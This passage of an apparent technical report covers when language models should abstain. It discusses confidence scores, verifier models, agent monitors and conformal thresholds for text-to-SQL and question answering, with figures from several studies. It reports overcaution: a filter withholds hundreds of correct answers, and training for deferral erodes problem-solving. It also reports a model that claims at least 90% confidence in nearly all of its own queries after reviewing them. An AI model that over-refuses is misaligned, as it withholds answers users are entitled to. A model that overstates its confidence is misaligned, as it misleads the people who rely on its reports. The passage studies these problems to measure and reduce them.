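Suppose all eight replies are answers and three are right. The right ones receive 1 − t and the wrong ones −t, so t is subtracted from every reward and cancels out when the replies are compared. The model learns which answers are right but not how heavily mistakes are penalized. The threshold affects learning only when some replies are refusals. Terven and colleagues suggest this as one difficulty but have not shown that it caused the weak response.

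The matched-coverage study found a similar result for TruthRL, where changing the reward for declining barely changed coverage. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to a stated penalty, even without special training, but still too little when the penalty was high. Developers who need to adjust a system's caution can currently do so more dependably with a threshold on a separate score.

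### What declining too often costs

An evaluator can estimate how many right answers users lose when a model abstains by running a test twice, once normally and once with an instruction to make a best guess. The estimate is the number of additional right answers in the second run.

When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, the share of unanswered questions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent. Right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, and wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. Per 100 questions, the model had therefore avoided about 56 wrong answers and missed about 6 right ones by abstaining more often. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, abstaining more often gives the higher score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.1 points.

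Claude Opus 4.5 lost more right answers by abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when it was told to guess. If it then answered every question, abstaining had lost it 9 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 24 wrong ones. That improves its score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly 0.4 of the credit for a right one. These questions are hard, and most guesses at them fail. Abstaining as often on everyday questions, which a model usually gets right, would lose many more right answers.

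The filter in the October study is a clearer case of excessive caution. At a threshold of 0.85, it released answers to only 2 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both were right, so its risk was zero. The selector, using the same candidate answers and threshold, released about 418 answers, of which about 371 were right. The filter therefore withheld hundreds of correct answers that a better confidence score could have delivered with an error rate of 11 percent.

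Training a model to recognize its limits can also damage its ability to solve problems. Yang and colleagues trained six open models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. When they fine-tuned the models to output only the decision, the models kept on average 33.7 percent of their original performance in math and 19.9 percent in science. Passing a problem on was then the right choice more often, because the models could no longer solve many problems they had been able to solve before the training.

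Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions preserved about 100 percent of performance in both subjects. On math, one model trained this way chose correctly 87.8 percent of the time, compared with the 79.0 percent reported earlier for a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning that changes fewer of the model's parameters also preserved nearly all of the math ability in the two models tested. The damage is therefore avoidable, but to detect it, a developer must measure how well the model solves problems before and after training, not just its rate of good refusals.

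## Whether a system can tell that its query is wrong

In the previous section, a selector released hundreds of right answers that a filter with the same threshold withheld, because the selector had better estimates of which answers were right. A system that writes queries also needs such estimates, and can base them on the text of the query, the result, the layout of the database and, for an agent, the record of its attempts.

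### Signals from the model's own output

A language model writes a query one token (a short piece of text) at a time and gives each token a probability. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a confidence score for the whole query, but the score can be high even when a crucial token has a low probability. Suppose a query for where people named Max live has ten tokens. The model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99, but gives the column name, `place`, only 0.55. The average then corresponds to 0.93 per token, which is high even though the model nearly chose `birthplace`.

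Another signal is agreement. The developer has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how often the queries or their results match. If three of five queries return Lyon and Graz and two return Ulm and Riga, agreement is 0.6.

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all five queries for revenue from customers in Lyon include the pending order, they all return 130 and agreement is perfect. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example of such a mistake. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and the query counts the rows that name the state in the location column. It returns 2 instead of 213 because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago.

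### A second model as a verifier

A verifier is a separate call to a language model that judges whether a query answers the question. It receives the question, the table definitions and the query. The developer can ask it for YES or NO and use the probability of YES, or ask it for a number from 0 to 100.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared these signals on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries per question, and the study scored the most frequent one, which was right for 45.1 percent of the questions. The table gives each signal's AUROC, the chance that a right query scores higher than a wrong one.

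| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Agreement among results | 0.613 |
| Token probabilities | 0.669 |
| Agreement among query texts | 0.675 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Verifier: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

The test in the first row, which an answer gate uses, checks whether a query runs and returns rows. It did no better than chance at telling right queries from wrong ones, because wrong queries often run and return rows too.

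The GPT-4o verifier beat agreement by the most on the simpler queries, 0.755 to 0.638, because GPT-4o-mini often made the same mistake in all eight attempts. The verifier also did well on questions that need arithmetic, such as calculating percentages. Only 27.7 percent of the queries for those questions were right. It did slightly worse than agreement on queries that group rows, but there were only 69 of those.

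Combining two companies' models helped because they made different mistakes. The combined score also had a calibration error of 3 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o and 21 for Claude. This comparison favors the combination, because Richardson fitted the combined score to labeled examples but used the single verifiers' scores without adjusting them.

With all the signals combined, and a threshold chosen on half of the questions, the system answered 27 percent of the other half and got 24 percent of those answers wrong. At a penalty of 1, this scores about 14 points per hundred questions, while answering everything loses about 10. A stricter threshold lowered the share of wrong answers to 14 percent, but the system then answered only 9 percent of the questions, or about 36. With agreement as the only signal, no threshold kept the share of wrong answers to 40 percent or less.

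Asking the model to review its own query did not reliably reveal errors. One round of revision raised accuracy from 45.1 to 46.8 percent, but the model then reported at least 90 percent confidence in 99 percent of its queries.

Wrong queries are also harder for a verifier to detect when a better model writes them. The GPT-4o-mini verifier's AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.677 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries. These models are all old now, so the ranking of the signals matters more than the exact figures.

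### Verifiers on unfamiliar databases

A firm that answers many questions about the same database could train a small verifier instead of paying for a large one each time. Richardson trained several small verifiers on 6,400 labeled queries. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on databases in the training data, but about 0.66 on others.

Part of that drop may come from a change in how the score is calculated. The score for new databases is an average over the eight databases, and GPT-4o, which had no special training, also falls from 0.770 to 0.710 when its score is averaged that way. GPT-4o still beat the trained verifiers on every new database. Training on 28 databases instead of eight helped only slightly, and using a larger trained model did not help.

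For a firm with one stable database, a small trained classifier can be a better verifier than GPT-4o. At a target risk of 20 percent, the system answered 21 percent of the questions with the classifier and 9 percent with GPT-4o.

### A commercial score put to the test

Venkat and Anjali audited the confidence score in their own company's product, which shows an answer with or without a warning, or withholds it. The score combines agreement among five answers with checks on whether the tables exist, the joins make sense and the numbers in the text match the data. Its designers had chosen the weights by judgment.

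On BIRD, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers, the score had an AUROC of only 0.624. Using it to decide which answers to withhold blocked 35.7 percent of the right answers and 43.7 percent of the wrong ones. The main fault was that one part of the score was the lower of two numbers, one for agreement and one from a checklist. The checklist number fell to zero whenever a judge model found an unsupported claim, even in the commentary around the answer, which the product's own prompt had asked for. Answers with such claims were right about as often as the rest.

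They then wrote a simpler rule that scores the answer shown to the user by the share of the five answers whose results match it. Certain faults can lower the score. The system withholds the answer for a missing table or a bad join, and adds a warning for lesser faults. They fixed the rule, its thresholds and four hypotheses before generating any answers for Spider. The table counts answers shown with a warning as delivered.

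| Rule on Spider | AUROC | Right, delivered | Wrong, delivered | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | none | 910 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Original score | 0.566 | 464 | 33 | 446 | 40 |
| Agreement with checks | 0.725 | 830 | 47 | 80 | 26 |
| Agreement alone | 0.749 | 876 | 47 | 34 | 26 |

The new rule ranked answers better than the original score did, as the main hypothesis predicted. It withheld 8.8 percent of the right answers, compared with 49.0 percent for the original score, but delivered 14 more wrong ones. Under the penalty rule, agreement alone scores higher than delivering everything once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1.3 points, and the original score matches it only at a penalty of about 29.

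The checks helped little on these questions. They withheld 46 additional right answers but no additional wrong ones, and put warnings on 111 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. In a separate test, the checks written in ordinary code caught all 240 errors the researchers had planted to test them. Real mistakes seldom took those forms in these tidy databases, so the checks might be more useful in a messier one.

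Empty results were almost always wrong on BIRD, which led to the prediction that accuracy on Spider would be at least 30 points lower when the result was empty than when it was not. The difference was only about 20 points, and 73 percent of the Spider answers with empty results were right. A developer should therefore test how often empty results are wrong on the actual database before letting a gate reject them.

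The test has other weaknesses. Spider yielded only 73 wrong answers, fewer than the researchers' minimum of 100. They also lost the program that generated the answers and had to rebuild it after registering the hypotheses. A language model labelled the answers right or wrong, and people checked only ten of its labels. But the new rule also beat the original, 0.669 to 0.551, when the labels came from comparing results with the reference, so the main finding is probably sound.

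These results are more favorable to agreement than Richardson's. When GPT-5.1 was asked directly for the probability that an answer was right, its estimates ranked answers better than agreement did on Spider, about as well in one BIRD run and worse in another. The average of the two signals ranked answers better than agreement alone every time, though by a smaller margin when the labels came from the reference queries. Comparing each answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the AUROC on Spider from 0.749 to 0.800, which is further evidence that models from different companies make different mistakes.

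### Checks against an ontology

A database rejects a query that names a missing column. An ontology, which describes the kinds of things in a knowledge graph and how they can be related, allows stricter checks. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, used an ontology to check SPARQL queries that GPT-4 wrote about the insurance database described earlier.

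In the ontology, the property soldByAgent leads from a policy to the agent who sold it. GPT-4 sometimes wrote the property backward, as if the policy had sold the agent. The checking program compares each pattern in the query with the ontology, finds an agent where a policy should be, and writes a sentence explaining the mismatch. GPT-4 then gets the query and the explanation and tries again. If three repairs fail, the system replies that it does not know.

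With this loop, 72.55 percent of the answers were right, 8 percent were "unknown" and about 19 percent were wrong. Excluding the "unknown" responses, about 21 percent of the answers were wrong. Without the loop, 54.2 percent were right. The remaining 45.8 percent probably included queries that failed to run, so the share of misleading answers may have fallen by less than the difference between 45.8 and 19 percent.

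Such a check can miss errors and reject good queries. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) illustrates this with three queries about Dublin.

| Question | Query | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Asks for Dublin's birth date | Flags it correctly, since a city can't have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Asks for Dublin's population | Flags it wrongly, since the ontology doesn't list that property |
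| Who founded Dublin? | Asks who was born in Dublin | Passes it wrongly, since people can be born in cities |

The check wasn't needed for the first query, which returns nothing when it runs.

They tested such checks on UniProt, a large public database of proteins, with agents built on seven language models. Flags from UniProt's own expert-written ontology were only slightly more precise than random flags. That ontology also flagged more right answers than one derived from the data or one that a language model wrote from a summary of the data. One likely reason is that UniProt's ontology contradicts some of UniProt's own data. Allemang and Sequeda got a better result with an older model and a different ontology, but they reported accuracy after repair and did not count how many flags were correct. Anyone who plans to use an ontology this way should first count its false alarms on queries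 known to be right.

### Preventing the mistake

A developer can also remove some of the model's choices. In the same insurance database, one table links people to policies as holders, agents or underwriters, and only a two-letter code distinguishes the roles. A query that omits the code runs without error. An ontology check could also miss a query that confuses holders with agents, because both roles link a person to a policy.

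*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system in which the language model only picks from a list of approved concepts and routes between tables. A conventional program then writes the SQL, including the two-letter code, and refuses if it can't build a valid query. Ai ran 38 questions three times each and counted the outcomes separately.

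| System | Right | Wrong but executed | Right result, suspect query | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the SQL | 78 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| Model picks from approved concepts | 113 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The seven suspect queries returned the right result on this database, but a judge model thought they would go wrong on other data.

The study recorded only one refusal, so it provides little evidence about whether a system can recognize a doubtful query. The results do suggest that many wrong queries are avoidable, though the comparison favors Ai's system. It had a handmade description of the business that the other system lacked, and Ai developed it while looking at the test questions. Ai also excluded six of the 44 questions after seeing the outputs. With those restored, Ai's system was right in all three runs on 38 questions, and the other system on 22.

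### The record of an agent's steps

An agent writes a query, checks the result and may try again several times, leaving a record of errors, empty results and changes of approach. Song and colleagues trained two small classifiers to monitor that record. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and it can refuse before the agent takes a step. The other estimates whether the agent will end with a right answer, and it can stop the agent midway or withhold the final answer. In one case, the agent pooled all of a patient's past hospital stays when the question was about the current one, and the monitor withheld the answer.

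The monitor, called Sentinel, was tested on 2,101 new questions about hospital records. With GPT-4o as the agent and a penalty of 1, coverage fell from 84 to 55 percent, and the accuracy of the delivered answers rose from 54 to 69 percent. Users got about 22 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per hundred questions. The reliability score rose from 8 to 24 percent; declining every question would score 3 percent. Stopping early also cut the agent's steps by 13 percent without lowering the score.

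At penalties of 4 and 9, the monitor withheld nearly every answer and scored about the same as declining every question. It rated only three answers as more than 90 percent likely to be right. Withholding the rest was the correct policy for such an unreliable agent, but it left users with almost no answers.

The record helped most when an agent's failures were obvious. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was right 22 percent of the time, the AUROC rose from 0.742 with the question alone to 0.898 after one step. For GPT-4o, it rose only from 0.705 to 0.762 over the whole run. Song and colleagues suspect that the record will become less useful as agents improve and their failures look more like successes.

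The ability to refuse before the first step probably looks better here than it would in a hospital. The unanswerable questions in the training data came from about 16 short templates, and a simple program that looked only at the words in the question separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. Only 3 percent of the test questions were unanswerable, so nearly all of the gain came from withholding final answers. The labels are also uncertain, because on 93 difficult cases where two human raters agreed, the model that labeled the answers matched their verdict only 74 percent of the time.

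### Scores with too few values

A threshold can separate answers only if their scores differ. Venkat and Anjali found 437 Spider answers tied at exactly 0.59 under the original score. The thresholds on either side of that group withhold about 5 percent and 49 percent of the right answers, and no threshold withholds a share in between.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) call this problem score collapse in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They gave a small language model 10,705 questions, mostly about short passages of text, and it answered 81 percent correctly. They then looked for thresholds at which at least 90 or 95 percent of the delivered answers would be correct.

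| Source of the score | Distinct values | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence with its answer | 8 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| The same model judges the answer in a separate call | 13 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya, a model built to output probabilities | Many | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| A probe of the model's internal state | Many | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

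The judge and Laya rank answers about equally well, but at the 90 percent target Laya can deliver more than a hundred times as many answers. The judge gives so many answers the same score that lowering the threshold by one step admits a large group, including too many wrong ones. Laya fails at the 95 percent target, which shows that having many distinct scores isn't enough if wrong answers are mixed in near the top.

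Choosing a score by its calibration error would have led to the wrong choice, because calibration error doesn't measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The error was 7 points for each of the first three scores and 22 for the probe, though rescaling the probe's scores cut it to 0.6 points. The probe did worse on six new sets of questions, where a system using it could deliver only 20.7 percent of the answers at 95 percent accuracy.

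These tests did not involve SQL, but agreement has the same limitation, because five answers allow only six possible scores. More samples allow finer distinctions. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, going from 10 to 50 samples raised the number of distinct scores from 7–9 to 24–46. However, more samples require more computation, and a model that writes the same wrong query 50 times still gets the top score.

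### A threshold with a guarantee

**Conformal abstention** uses labeled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of wrong answers below a set limit. The developer collects n questions, runs the system on them and labels each answer right or wrong. For each possible threshold, let k be the number of wrong answers that the system would deliver. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

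(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. Suppose n is 99, α is 0.10 and the score is agreement among five answers.

| Threshold | Answers delivered | Wrong answers (k) | (k + 1) / (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 15 | 0.16 |

The developer chooses 0.8. With fewer than nine labeled questions, no threshold would qualify, and the system would have to decline everything.

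To see why this works, suppose the developer also knew how the system would do on the next question. They could then choose the lowest threshold that delivers at most 10 wrong answers across all 100 questions. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 100, its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 10 percent. The developer doesn't know how the system will do on it, so the formula adds 1 to k, as if the next answer were wrong. That can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never delivers more wrong answers.

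One of the argument's two assumptions is that the labeled and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new database or group of users can break this assumption, as happened when the mix of groups changed in the test by Salem and colleagues.

The other assumption is that the loss is bounded and never rises when the threshold does. The number of wrong answers per question asked meets this condition, but selective risk can rise, as System C's did from 16.7 to 20 percent when a higher threshold cut its answers from six to five. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the general method, proves that without this condition the error can exceed the limit by any amount up to the largest possible loss.

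In the example, the guarantee's limit of 10 percent applies to all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among delivered answers can be higher. Of the 60 answers delivered at the chosen threshold, 9 are wrong, which is 15 percent. The limit also holds only on average over both the labeled sample and the next question, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low.

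*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies the method to models that answer from memory. The model rates how similar its sampled answers are, and this rating serves as the score. The method kept the rate of false answers within the limit on several question sets. On a set with long answers, using this score led the model to decline much less often than using a score based on token probabilities.

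No such method can make up for a poor score or a weak model. Richardson used a stricter procedure that limits selective risk, the error rate among the questions a system answers, with high probability. For a model that was right 45 percent of the time, the lowest limit the procedure could certify was 40 percent, with the model answering 16 percent of the questions.

### What the labels do to the guarantee

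The method takes the developer's labels as the truth. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* tested what happens when those labels are wrong. Four models specialized in SQL each wrote 50 queries for each of 508 Spider questions. A question's score was the share of a model's queries in the largest group that returned the same result. The researchers set a 10 percent limit on wrong answers, chose the score threshold on half of the questions and measured wrong answers on the other half. They repeated this with 200 different splits.

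They chose the threshold in the usual way, counting an answer as right if it matched the reference result on the benchmark's own database. Then they checked the delivered answers against a test suite of many databases. For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged the answers without seeing the reference queries or the automatic labels. The table shows wrong answers as a percentage of all questions.

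| Who decides what is wrong | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The method met the limit when scored by its own labels, but the experts judged that it delivered nearly twice as many wrong answers as the limit allowed. Scoring with the stricter test suite is also unreliable, because it undercounts wrong answers for one model and overcounts them for the other. The experts judged most of the answers the suite rejected to be acceptable, and 15 to 18 percent of the answers it accepted to be wrong.

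Faulty reference queries are part of the reason, because an answer that matches a faulty reference counts as right. The estimate in the first section, that 17.5 percent of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query, comes from an AI audit and checks by two other human experts. The AI system flagged 73 questions as suspect, and the experts checked all of these and 80 others.

| Group of questions | Size of the group | Share the experts found defective | Estimated number |
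|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI system | 73 | 54.8% | 40 |
| Examined by the AI system but not flagged | 130 | 20.0% | 26 |
| Not examined, because the suite had rejected no answer | 305 | 7.5% | 23 |

The total is about 89 questions, or 17.5 percent. These two experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis, so an independent audit would be useful.

A score based on agreement can also miss the same errors as its labels. If half of the sampled queries average the bonuses with `AVG` and half divide the sum by `COUNT(*)`, they all return 300 on the original Staff table, so they agree perfectly and either query is labelled correct. When the researchers compared two sets of labels, each of the four agreement scores looked better for all four models under the labels from the same databases used to group its queries.

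A firm that wants to rely on such a guarantee should have people label a sample of answers to its own users' questions. Labeling costs more than running reference queries, but the limit then applies to what those people consider wrong. At a limit of 1 percent, the formula requires at least 99 labeled questions, even if the system delivers no wrong answers.
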